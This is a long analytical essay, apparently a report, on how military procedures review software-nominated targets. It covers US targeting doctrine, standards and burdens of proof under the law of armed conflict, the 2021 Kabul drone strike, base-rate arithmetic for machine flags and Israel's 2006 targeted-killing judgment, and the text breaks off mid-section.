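# Approving and rejecting machine-nominated targets: how review procedures can favour striking

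## The steps from machine nomination to strike

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon, or some other means, to it. People used to do all the choosing. An analyst studied photographs, intercepts and reports, then proposed a target such as a bridge or a fuel depot. Armed forces now also use software, such as Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System, to search the same kinds of data and propose people and places to attack. A machine-nominated target is a person, object or place that software has proposed for attack, before any human has made a decision on it. A reviewer, who may be an analyst, a lawyer or a commanding officer, then has to approve or reject it before a strike.

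The United States has published a good deal about how a proposal becomes a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out targeting doctrine for all the services, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) lays down what a target file must contain and who checks it. Both are public, although many pages of the 2016 text are marked "For Official Use Only". It became known outside the military when Aftergood (2016) wrote about its disclosure in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. The Joint Chiefs have since superseded the 2018 publication, and a 2022 edition of the standards (3370.01D) has followed the 2016 one (3370.01B), so details such as deadlines may have changed.

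### One nomination, followed through

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence cell runs software that compares satellite pictures and phone records from a river town. The software flags a brick building on the edge of the town as a rocket assembly workshop, with a score of 0.87. Lorries come to the building at night, and a phone belonging to a known member of an armed group has been there six times in a month. A farm co-operative repaired tractors in the building until at least last year.

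The first step is what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a target development nomination. Any combatant command, service or agency may submit one, with whatever images and diagrams help to explain it. Those are all organisations, so the workshop would presumably enter the queue under the name of the unit that runs the software. At this point nobody has decided that it is a target, only that it is worth working on. (Confusingly, the word "nomination" comes back later in the process for a different act, the choice of already validated targets for attack in a given period.)

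Next, targeting staff develop the proposal by building an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes this folder as the evidence that a building is, for instance, an insurgent weapons cache and not a shop full of civilians. The workshop's folder would give its location and function, what it does for the enemy, what would happen if it stopped doing it, what a strike might damage nearby, and the sources for this information. Someone independent then checks that the folder meets the standards and is properly documented. If it passes, the workshop becomes a candidate target; if not, the folder goes back to the nominating unit with detailed feedback.

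Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate. By default, the command sends its request to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepts). Each votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency judges only, within its own discipline, whether the building has the function and serves the enemy listed in the folder. Whether it should be attacked is considered in the next step. An imagery analyst who believes that rockets are assembled in the building, but knows that a school bus stops outside, would still concur and mention the bus stop in a comment.

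The Joint Chiefs of Staff's position on vetting shifted somewhat between their 2016 and 2018 documents. In the first, they wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated", though they let commanders skip it at their own operational risk. In the second, they described it as optional, to be started by a commander when the risk of mischaracterising a target is high or when the target may have both civilian and military uses. They advised against vetting everything, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. They also said that the agencies' answers do not restrict a commander's authority to engage, so a commander could still strike the workshop after four votes against it, even though those votes would be strong evidence of the risk.

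Validation checks whether attacking the workshop would be lawful and within the commander's orders. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, but the decision is up to the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, or a general or admiral acting for the commander, typically the head of operations. Under rules the Joint Chiefs of Staff set in 2016, the workshop can go on the joint target list without restrictions, or on the restricted target list with a note of what the restriction is, why it exists, how long it lasts and who may lift it. It can also come off every target list, in which case it may belong on the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The database keeps the validation result, but the published steps include no list of rejected candidates to block a second nomination of the same building a month later. This matters more when software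 that runs every night makes the nominations.

A target also goes through validation twice, first as "valid for planning" and then, closer to the attack, as "valid for engagement". The Joint Chiefs separate the two stages so that planners do not have to drop a target because of conditions, such as civilians nearby, that may change before the day of the strike.

Approval turns a list of possible targets into a list of intended ones. Air, land and sea commanders pick from the validated targets, a working group merges and ranks their choices, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the result, which is called the joint integrated prioritized target list. A place on the list does not guarantee a strike, since there may not be enough aircraft or munitions to strike every target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole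 list ineffective and force planners to find a different set. This is probably sound advice for a fuel network, where hitting three depots out of four may achieve nothing. But it draws attention to the harm that removing a target can do, and the same passage has no matching caution about adding one.

In the final stage, execution, staff match a weapon to the building and estimate the damage around it, a tasking order goes out, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. This stage can include one more check. In a sample folder for a missile target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff include a note that the ground commander must confirm positive identification (the US requirement to identify a target as a lawful one before attacking it) and make sure that no civilians are in the target area. Because this is only a sample, the check may not be required in every folder.

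The steps so far describe deliberate targeting, which is planned ahead. If the workshop were identified as an urgent target during the current cycle, which usually lasts 24 hours, it would go through dynamic targeting instead. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same general standards of rigour apply, but staff might not describe the target in as much detail, and they can treat it as fully developed once the intelligence is enough to meet the operational and legal requirements. The working procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual shared by the US services. Its distribution is restricted, so the public record has less detail about these faster decisions.

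Even in deliberate targeting, commands may tailor how they validate and list targets, as long as authorised officers still add the targets to the list. The published rules therefore fix who signs, but the amount of checking done before signing can vary a great deal.

### What software changes at the first step

The most obvious effect of machine nomination is a larger number of candidates. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to limit a vetting session to about 20 candidates and to give the agencies ten working days to answer. An expedited request gets an answer within 48 hours, and a command that wants a faster answer or a longer list has to justify it. If the cell's software produced 60 nominations a day, vetting them all would take three full sessions daily. The cell could let a queue build up, repeatedly justify faster answers or longer lists, or send most of the proposals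 to validation without vetting, which is optional. The 2018 reasoning about scarce agency capacity points towards the last option, but neither document shows how often commands take it.

Software that fills in the fields of a target folder also removes a less obvious filter on weak proposals. An analyst who builds a folder by hand has to explain what a building does for the enemy, and one who struggles to do so may well drop the idea. The quality check at the development stage may not replace that filter, because it tests whether the folder meets the standards and has its documentation, and a complete folder can still be wrong. For example, six records of a phone at a building fill the evidence field even if the phone's owner was there to have a tractor repaired.

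A reviewer can read a score of 0.87 as an 87% chance that the building assembles rockets, but only if somebody has checked past proposals with scores near 0.87 and found that about 87% of them were right. Otherwise, the score may mean only that this building resembles earlier targets more closely than most buildings do. Even if the score is well calibrated, about 13 in every hundred proposals with that score will be wrong, and the reviewer cannot tell from the score which ones they are.

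Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It seems likely to affect someone reviewing a tidy folder with a high score, one of 60 that day.

### Standard, burden and default

The reviewer can be wrong about the workshop in two ways. A wrongful strike is an attack on someone or something that was not a lawful target, such as the building if it were still a tractor shed. A missed target is a lawful target that the review rejected, such as the building if it did assemble rockets. Better evidence can make both errors rarer, but with the same evidence, a stricter rule for approving strikes can reduce wrongful strikes only by missing more targets, and a looser rule does the reverse.

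Three rules govern that trade-off, and people often confuse them when arguing about how strict a review is. The standard of proof is how certain the decision-maker must be before a strike is allowed. The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, which falls either on whoever proposes the target or on whoever objects to it. The default is the outcome if the reviewer does nothing, or does only the minimum the procedure requires.

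Suppose the reviewer has read the folder and thinks it 75% likely that the building is a rocket-assembly workshop. The folder doesn't say whether the farm co-operative has moved out. Under the initial rules, she must be 70% sure to approve a target, anyone who objects must provide evidence, and a folder she doesn't act on does not lead to a strike. She approves the workshop as a target because she is above the 70% threshold and nobody has produced a lease or a witness to show that the farmers are still there.

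Raise the standard from 70% to 90% and leave the rest alone. She now rejects the same building on the same evidence.

If the standard returns to 70% but the burden of proof moves, the nominating cell has to show that the co-operative has gone. It has no evidence of this, so the nomination fails, at least until someone checks. The reviewer's own estimate is still 75%, which would have been enough before the burden moved. Moving the burden changes which side loses when evidence is missing, and in wartime, with the building on the far side of a front line, a lot of evidence is missing.

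The default applies when the reviewer never reaches an estimate. Suppose her shift ends before she opens the workshop's folder. The workshop is safe for the night if unreviewed folders are held, but if they go forward automatically at six o'clock, it moves to the next stage without anyone having applied the standard or the burden. A default can also operate while a human is at the desk. If the form opens with "approve" already selected and one click sends it, approving takes the least effort, and the log will still show a human decision.

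The rules work separately, so a strict version of one can hide a loose version of another. A 95% standard has no effect on a folder that nobody reads, even if the force that announced it is sincere. The legal rules on doubt have the same limitation in practice, because a reviewer who has not read the folder will have no doubts to resolve.

The formal default in the American steps is not to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that a candidate does not become a target until a designated authority validates it, so a candidate stays off the target list if nobody acts. Once it is on the list, inaction keeps it there, at least until its intelligence goes out of date, and somebody has to act to remove it sooner. It still cannot be struck unless a component puts it forward and a commander approves the final list.

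That counts in the procedure's favour, but whatever the written default, a review can still work in practice as a presumption in favour of striking. An officer may have to sign before anyone strikes the workshop. But if signing takes a few seconds, refusing takes an afternoon of phone calls, and the commander expects 60 answers by evening, the strike will probably go ahead unless somebody makes a special effort to stop it.

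## How certain a reviewer must be

No treaty or manual sets a percentage for how certain a reviewer must be. The law of armed conflict has a rule for cases of doubt and a duty to check, and armed forces add their own standards, such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty". The reviewer with the brick building in her queue has to work out which of these apply to her and how much they require beyond the software's 0.87.

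### The treaty rules on doubt and checking

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that regulates how states fight wars against one another. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

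The rule on objects is the narrower of the two. Nasu and Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, pointed out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) that it leaves out objects without a purely civilian purpose, such as transport and communications facilities, and applies only to doubt about how the enemy is using an object. The rule probably covers a shed where farmers repaired tractors, because the claim in the folder is that an armed group now uses it as a workshop.

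Neither article fixes how much doubt is too much. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) report from the drafting conference's records that the delegates rejected two proposals. Australia wanted a person presumed to be a civilian "until his status is otherwise established", while Belgium and Britain wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to think that he was about to commit a hostile act. The threshold can hardly be any doubt at all, since armies have always attacked with some doubt remaining. It is widely agreed that an attack cannot rest on speculation, but beyond that states have adopted their own readings. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. So for a British reviewer,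 the danger of waiting affects how much doubt the law tolerates.

Article 57(2)(a) also requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, allowing for both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, weighs the civilians a check would spare against the time and staff it would take and the targets that would be lost. A check that halves the errors is worth much more when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in a hundred is. A force can't weigh these without knowing its error rate, so Wolf puts measuring that rate first. He also argues that the duty covers the choice of software, of the data it looks for and of the score at which it nominates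 someone. Legal commentaries mostly discuss the duty for individual targets, so this is an extension, but a sensible one, because a mistake in any of those choices can kill a civilian, just as a careless review can.

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including Britain and France. The United States and Israel have not, so the treaty does not bind them, but customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, may. Wolf thinks that the duty to verify is probably customary, including in wars against armed groups. The rules on doubt are more contested. Schmitt and Schauss regard the rules for both persons and objects as customary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepts the rule for persons, but its experts could not agree on objects. Nasu and Watts call the whole matter unsettled.

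### The American change of position

The US Defense Department has taken both sides of that argument. In the first edition of its *Law of War Manual*, in 2015, it wrote that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. Commanders could not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", but otherwise they could act on the information they had. The department's lawyers argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and that fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians, which would put more civilians in danger.

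Academics and politicians objected, and in March 2022 the Defense Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee that she would look at the issue again. Under the manual's July 2023 revision, decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In the department's press release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, officials called this a "legal duty", announced a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets, and assured commanders that they could still act "at the speed of relevance".

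The old and new texts would often lead to the same answer for the workshop. Under either, a reviewer would reject a folder of pure guesswork and approve one with strong evidence. The revision matters most when the folder is nearly empty or the evidence is evenly balanced, because the reviewer now starts by presuming the workshop is protected. But "indicates" is a low standard, and six visits by a known member's phone arguably meet it.

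Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far. Under the Protocol the attacker treats someone as a civilian only in case of doubt, whereas under the revised manual soldiers must presume civilian status in every case. They also ask whether a senior commander can overcome the presumption on behalf of the soldiers below him. This could matter a lot for machine nominations, because if a general decides that everyone above a certain score belongs to the enemy, it is unclear whether a reviewer further down still has to presume that those people are civilians.

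In another post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, Lawless worries instead about how much evidence the manual requires. The manual disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof" and asks for an honest and genuine belief, but lawyers disagree over whether that belief must also be reasonable by some outside measure. A presumption is only as strong as the evidence needed to overcome it. According to Lawless, this one is strong when staff have time and surveillance aircraft, and weak when a squad leader is under fire. In the squad leader's case, he suggests, it may hardly count as a legal presumption.

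The US government's position on objects is confused. The manual's July 2023 text, which seems to be the current one, applies the presumption to both persons and objects. But according to Lawfare, the Army's legal school tells students in a deskbook that the United States does not apply it to objects as a matter of law. Whether the revision changed anything in practice is also disputed. Michael Meier, a senior Army legal adviser, wrote that the presumption already reflected what US forces do. Cox, in Articles of War, questioned whether the doctrine Meier relied on shows that.

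### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American forces usually express the standard of proof as positive identification, or PID. Schmitt and Schauss quote rules-of-engagement cards for US troops in Iraq that define it as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". The Joint Chiefs of Staff used nearly the same definition in their method for estimating collateral damage, declassified in 2009, but required the object to be "functionally and geospatially defined", meaning that staff must know what it does and exactly where it is. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, which reproduces that definition, also quotes Israel's statement that it attacked people and objects in Gaza in 2014 only on reasonable certainty.

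None of these texts explains how much certainty "reasonable certainty" requires. According to the Just Security analysis, the phrase can mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, a US Army lawyer quoted there, dislikes the phrase because he thinks "certainty" suggests a fixed and rather high quantity of evidence, when a small unit in contact with the enemy may reasonably act on much less.

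The wording may also have changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. The latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check what the current doctrine requires for PID.

The "near certainty" standard sounds stricter and comes from presidential policy, not the law of war. Successive presidents have tightened and loosened it in their rules for counterterrorism strikes away from recognised battlefields.

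| Rules | Certainty that the approved target is there | Certainty that no civilian will be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | Near | Near |
| 2017, Trump (according to press reports) | Reasonable | Near |
| 2022, Biden | Near | Near |
| Since 30 January 2025, Trump | 2017 rules reinstated | 2017 rules reinstated |

The White House (2022) told Congress that the Biden memorandum applied outside "areas of active hostilities", and Kokotakis (2023) explained, after the memorandum was partially declassified, that this meant everywhere except Iraq and Syria. According to the latest official account, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025, and the rules from his first term have governed strikes outside those areas since. A month after the rescission, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*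 reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive loosening constraints on commanders and widening the range of people they could target.

These rules are also easier to set aside than the table suggests. The 2017 framework reportedly let the president relax any restriction for a particular operation or area, and the Just Security analysis noted that officials could then describe a strike as compliant without mentioning the exception. The Biden rules also allowed exceptions. None of these rules would help the farmers in the river town if the town were in an ordinary war zone, unless a commander chose to apply the stricter standard there.

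A reviewer can be nearly certain that the approved target is present without knowing whether he was a fighter. Just Security points out that the 2013 guidance set no standard for deciding whether someone was a fighter and left that to lower-level military rules. Its accounts of the 2022 memorandum differ. *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules* describes a standard of near certainty that the target is present, while *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* describes near certainty that he belongs to an approved group. The second standard would be far more demanding for a reviewer whose main evidence of membership is a machine-generated score.

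The condition about civilians may close some of the gap. Arguably, an official who is nearly certain that a strike will kill no civilians must also be nearly certain that the target is not a civilian. But an official could read the condition as covering only bystanders, in which case it adds no requirement about the target.

### A fixed threshold or a sliding scale

Schmitt and Schauss think the law tolerates more uncertainty the more valuable the target is, so it is a mistake to look for a single threshold. An attack passes their test if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the identification is right, whether the weapon will kill or destroy the target, and how closely that death or damage is tied to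 the effect the commander wants. The probability of causing the harm depends on whether the identification is wrong and whether the weapon works.

For a person, the chance that the weapon kills is about the same whoever he is, so it cancels out. Write *p* for the probability that the identification is right, *V* for the value of the effect (already discounted if his death might not achieve it) and *H* for the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. The condition becomes

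*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*).

If the effect and the harm weigh the same, the reviewer must be more than 50% sure. For a minor fighter whose death is worth a ninth of the harm, she must be more than 90% sure. For a commander whose death is worth nine times the harm, she need only be just over 10% sure.

That last result is hard to accept, because it allows an attack on someone who is very probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss would likely resist it. They warn against applying the formula mechanically, say that nobody can really put numbers on these values, and accept that speculation is never enough. But they write that a sufficiently valuable target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, and their inequality includes no minimum level of certainty.

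Other scholars set a minimum level of certainty. Adil Haque, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise him, requires a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target before military value is weighed. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and must be reliable enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, Haque requires more certainty as the target's military value falls, because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. Geoffrey Corn borrows a range of standards from American search-and-seizure law. He requires reasonable suspicion for obvious military targets, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians thought to be taking part in the fighting. Away from active hostilities, he would require something like clear and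 convincing proof. Hardly anyone in this debate defends a single level of certainty for all of war, but scholars disagree about whether there is a minimum that applies however great the target's military value.

The sliding scale describes combat fairly, since a soldier who waits to be 90% certain may be killed, but it fits a queue of machine nominations much less well. The command that wants the strikes also estimates their value, so a reviewer who approves a target at 40% certainty can always justify the decision by saying the target was important. The scale also implies a higher standard for planned reviews. Just Security argues that when senior staff have time, good surveillance and several chances to strike, the reasonable standard may come close to near certainty, and a planned review usually has at least some of those advantages. If reviewers are hurried because they receive 60 nominations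 a day, the force has created that hurry, and counting it as one of the "circumstances" would let an army lower its own standard of proof by buying faster software.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

A force can declare that it met its standard of certainty and still be wrong. During the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, human analysts expecting another attack followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours and concluded that it was carrying explosives. A drone crew destroyed the car in a courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said soon after the strike that the procedures had been followed correctly. On 17 September General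 Kenneth McKenzie, who ran US operations in the region, said that the force had acted on reasonable certainty and had made a mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. His recommendations included adding someone to strike teams whose job is to question the team's conclusions.

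A force that was right 95% of the time would still kill the wrong person in one strike out of twenty, so one wrong strike does not prove that "reasonable certainty" is too low a standard. It is more troubling that watching the car for hours seems to have made the analysts surer without making them more accurate. A stricter standard might not have helped, because people who are convinced will probably report near certainty as sincerely as reasonable certainty. The law judges a decision on the information available at the time, so a review can find the strike lawful even though everyone it killed was a civilian.

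### What a machine score is worth

A reviewer of machine nominations also begins with a score that gives them a reason to believe the nomination. But the score usually rests on what Wolf calls proxy features. For example, lorries at night and a known member's phone may accompany rocket assembly, but it is the assembly that makes a building a military objective. A uniform is a strong proxy because in most regular armies nearly everyone who wears one is a soldier. Where fighters wear no uniform, software has to combine many weak proxies, and how often the combination is right depends heavily on which people it searches.

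Suppose that software searches the records of 100,000 men in a city, of whom 3%, or 3,000, are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and 3% of the other men. That gives 2,700 fighters and 2,910 others, so only 48% of the flagged men are fighters. The software rarely flags a given civilian, but there are so many civilians that it flags more of them than fighters. In a quieter city with the same number of men, 0.5% of them fighters, the software would flag 450 fighters and 2,985 others, so only 13% of the flagged men would be fighters. The display might look identical in both cities. A single accuracy figure, such as the 90% that journalists have reported for Lavender, is hard to interpret without knowing which of these proportions it describes.

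Raising the score at which the software nominates someone would make a larger share of nominations correct, but it would also miss more real targets. In an example of Wolf's, demanding a complete match makes 99% of the nominations correct but misses half of the real targets. Whoever picks the cut-off therefore sets part of the standard of proof before the review begins.

A 48% chance that a flagged man is a fighter leaves doubt under any plausible reading of Article 50, including the British one. Applied mechanically, the Schmitt and Schauss inequality would still permit an attack based on the flag alone if the value of killing a fighter were about 8% greater than the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. Applied this way to everyone the software flagged, it would put 2,910 men who are not fighters on the target list. To meet any stricter standard, the reviewer needs further evidence to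 distinguish the fighters from the others.

Suppose the reviewer has a further check that 80% of the flagged fighters, or 2,160 men, would pass. The table shows the maximum number of the 2,910 others who could also pass if fighters are to make up a given share of the approved group. No official text attaches percentages to the legal phrases, but 90% or 95% might be a fair guess for "reasonable certainty", and 99% for "near certainty".

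| Share of approved men who must be fighters | Non-fighters who may pass, out of 2,910 | How much likelier a fighter must be to pass than a non-fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | Fewer than 2,160 | 1.1 times |
| 70% | 926 | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 240 | 10 times |
| 95% | 114 | 20 times |
| 99% | 22 | 107 times |

A very weak check is enough to get past "more likely than not", but near certainty requires a check of a quality that few sources of intelligence could be shown to provide. In every row, 540 real fighters fail the check and become missed targets.

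The kind of check also matters. Confirming that the nominated person is male adds nothing, because everyone in this pool is a man. Looking again at the phone records that produced the flag adds little, unless the reviewer finds that they are wrong or belong to somebody else. Wolf distinguishes such plausibility tests, in which the operator asks whether the nomination looks right, from checks that apply features the software did not use. The second kind is much more likely to change the figure. For the workshop, the reviewer might get new imagery of what the lorries are unloading, or call someone who knows where the co-operative went.

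The force would also have to know how often the check wrongly approves non-fighters as targets. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 22 in 2,910, or about 0.75%, it would need to test the check on about 400 men known to be civilians and find that none were approved.

Besides deciding whether a man is a fighter, somebody has to establish before a strike that the person on the screen is that man, and the two probabilities multiply. A reviewer who is 90% sure that the man is a fighter and 90% sure that he is the person on the screen can be only about 81% sure that she is looking at a fighter, even though each judgement alone would meet a 90% standard.

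## Who has to prove that a target is valid or invalid

Moving the burden of proof can reverse a decision even when the standard stays the same, as the brick workshop showed. This can happen without any change in orders, if a reviewer stops asking the nominating cell to show why something is a target and starts asking everyone else to show why it is not.

### A minibus driver under both questions

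Suppose the software in the river town flags a minibus driver. His phone has exchanged calls with three known members of the armed group, and every Thursday it travels to a village where the group keeps a depot. The village also holds a market on Thursdays. Nobody has seen him with a weapon or knows who his passengers are. The reviewer must be 90% sure.

If she asks why he is a target, she asks the cell whether each item in the folder would look any different if he were only a driver. The calls and trips would look the same, because passengers phone drivers and the bus goes to the village whoever is on board. The cell has nothing else, so she rejects the nomination or sends it back with a request for, say, imagery of the people getting off. If he really is ferrying fighters, he is a missed target, at least for now.

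If she asks why the driver is not a target, she assumes the flag is correct and looks for evidence against it, such as a route licence or an account from a passenger, either of which might be enough. But the town is in enemy hands, the cell has no reason to look for such evidence, and the driver can't offer any because he doesn't know about the nomination. She finds none and approves. Her form records that he meets the 90% standard, because the procedure treats a nomination as proven until something contradicts it.

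The effect is easier to see across many nominations. In the city from the earlier example, about 48 of every 100 flagged men were fighters. Suppose staff run a further check on 100 of them, with these results:

| What the check finds | Fighters | Not fighters | "Show me why this is a target" | "Show me why it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that he fights | 28 | 2 | Approve | Approve |
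| Evidence that he does not | 1 | 19 | Reject | Reject |
| Nothing either way | 19 | 31 | Reject | Approve |

Reviewers approve 30 men under the first question, of whom 93% are fighters. Under the second, they approve 80 men, of whom 59% are fighters. Switching from the first question to the second therefore adds 19 fighters and 31 men who are not fighters to the target list. The force can still announce a 90% standard after the switch.

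Putting the burden of proof on the objector can be reasonable when someone has already examined the evidence. Appeal courts often let a verdict stand unless the losing side shows what was wrong with it, because a trial court has already heard the evidence. A commander could make the same argument for a target folder that an experienced analyst spent a week building. The argument is much weaker for a machine nomination, because the review may be the first time anyone has looked at the evidence.

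Targeting also lacks the independent judge and the defence lawyer who help make a burden of proof work in court. Lawless, in Articles of War, reads the Pentagon's revised manual as implicitly placing a "burden of persuasion" on the commander or other person who decides on the attack. That same person also judges whether the burden has been met. Lawless himself thinks it is risky to draw analogies from the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

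### The Israeli judgment of 2006

Israel's Supreme Court has ruled directly on who carries the burden of proof. During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000, Israeli forces adopted a policy of killing people they believed to be planning, ordering or carrying out attacks. Two human rights organisations asked the court to stop the policy. By their count, the operations had killed almost 300 members of armed organisations and about 150 civilians nearby by the end of 2005. The government replied that combat operations were not a matter for judges.

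In December 2006, in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Judges Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch rejected the government's reply but also denied the petition. They held that customary law forbids some targeted killings and permits others. Since the armed organisations did not meet the legal definition of combatants, their members were civilians, and an army may attack a civilian only for such time as he takes a direct part in hostilities.

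Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, attached four conditions. First, the army needs reliable and properly verified information about the person's identity and activity. Its burden of proof is "a heavy one", and if there is doubt, it must examine the matter carefully before attacking. Second, it must arrest the person instead if it can do so without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders. Third, an independent investigation after the attack must establish whether the army identified the right person. Fourth, any harm to bystanders must be proportionate. Another English translation, the Supreme Court of Israel's *HCJ 769/02*, words the first condition more strongly, requiring information that is "well based, strong and convincing".

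Barak combined two rules in one phrase. The army bears the burden of proof, and the standard of proof is "heavy", though he gave no figure for it. The first rule is clearer, and it means the minibus driver does not need an alibi. Barak also quoted two scholars of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who wrote that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious".

The army must also prove more than association. Barak counted a man as taking a direct part if he led fighters to or from the fighting or drove ammunition to the place where they would use it, but not if he sold them food or gave general logistical support. So even if the cell could show that the driver's passengers were fighters, it would still have to show where he was taking them, and a score for membership of the group is not evidence of that.

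A person's status can also change over time. Someone who took part in hostilities once or occasionally regains protection after cutting his ties with the organisation, but an established member who commits one hostile act after another remains a lawful target even while he rests between them. Old phone records might be quite good evidence that a man once helped the organisation but very poor evidence of whether he has since left it.

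In the judgment, Barak also quoted an argument for resolving doubt the other way. Michael Schmitt, co-author of the sliding-scale test, wanted "gray areas" resolved in favour of finding direct participation, so that civilians have a reason to keep well away from the fighting. Antonio Cassese, the petitioners' legal expert, wanted a narrow reading, to protect the innocent. But Schmitt was writing about legal doubt, over whether something a man is known to have done counts as direct participation. Where the facts are in doubt, he accepts the presumption of civilian status. A reviewer could easily confuse the two kinds of doubt. On Schmitt's view, a reviewer could justifiably cite a "grey area" to approve a strike on a man who certainly drove an ammunition lorry, but not on a man who may only have driven people to market.

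How well the judgment restrains strikes depends heavily on the investigation afterwards. Before the attack, the army itself decides whether it has met its burden of proof, and any outside scrutiny comes after the person is dead.

### The presumption about enemy forces

Other lawyers start with whether a person belongs to the enemy's forces. Corn, a law professor who previously advised the US Army's chief lawyer on the law of war, describes two opposing presumptions in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012). The first is that members of the enemy's forces, including organised armed groups, are lawful targets until something such as surrender, wounds or sickness takes them out of the fight. Their equipment and bases are also presumed to be lawful targets. The second is that everyone and everything else is protected. A person loses that protection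 by taking a direct part in hostilities, and an object loses it when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

An attacker can rightly presume that a soldier in uniform is a lawful target unless shown otherwise. He doesn't need evidence of what each member of an enemy infantry company did that week. Corn and Barak disagree about a member of an armed group who has no known role in any attack. Corn would presume him a lawful target, whereas Barak would require the army to prove what he does.

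Whichever of them is right, neither of Corn's presumptions can apply until someone has determined which group a person belongs to. A uniform usually makes that easy, but for the minibus driver it is the question the reviewer has to answer. If she treats the flag as proof of membership and then applies the presumption about members, she asks for evidence that he is harmless based on an inference nobody has checked. The reasoning is circular, because she presumes he is targetable as a member, and her only reason for calling him a member is the nomination she is supposed to be reviewing.

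A defender of the practice could fairly reply that human analysts also infer membership from phone records and acquaintances, but this suggests only that an analyst's unchecked guess shouldn't trigger the presumption either. The defender could also fairly say that no army can prove every fighter's membership again each night. Once somebody has established a man's membership to the required standard, the force can reasonably rely on that finding for a time and ask for a reason to drop it.

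A machine score can be part of the evidence for such a finding. Because 48 in every 100 flags are correct, the score alone would fail even a "more likely than not" test. If tests on a similar population showed that 99 in 100 were correct, most of this objection would disappear, though Barak would still want to know what the man does.

Military equipment is often an easier case. If software flags something as a tank, the reviewer can confirm this from the picture, and the presumption then covers it unless it is a wreck or a decoy. But she can't tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group. Similarly, a picture usually won't show whether fighters have borrowed a pickup truck.

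Corn might well accept much of this, since he argues that the law should tolerate less error as the consequences grow. He also concedes that any such framework will depend on the decision-maker's good faith.

### Votes in American target vetting

Under American procedures, the nominator bears the burden of proof at first, and part of it then shifts to anyone who objects. Procedures released in 2016 for counterterrorism strikes on named people required the nominating agency to consult lawyers on whether the person would be a lawful target and to prepare a profile of him (Northern Public Radio, 2016). The other agencies met to discuss him only after these steps.

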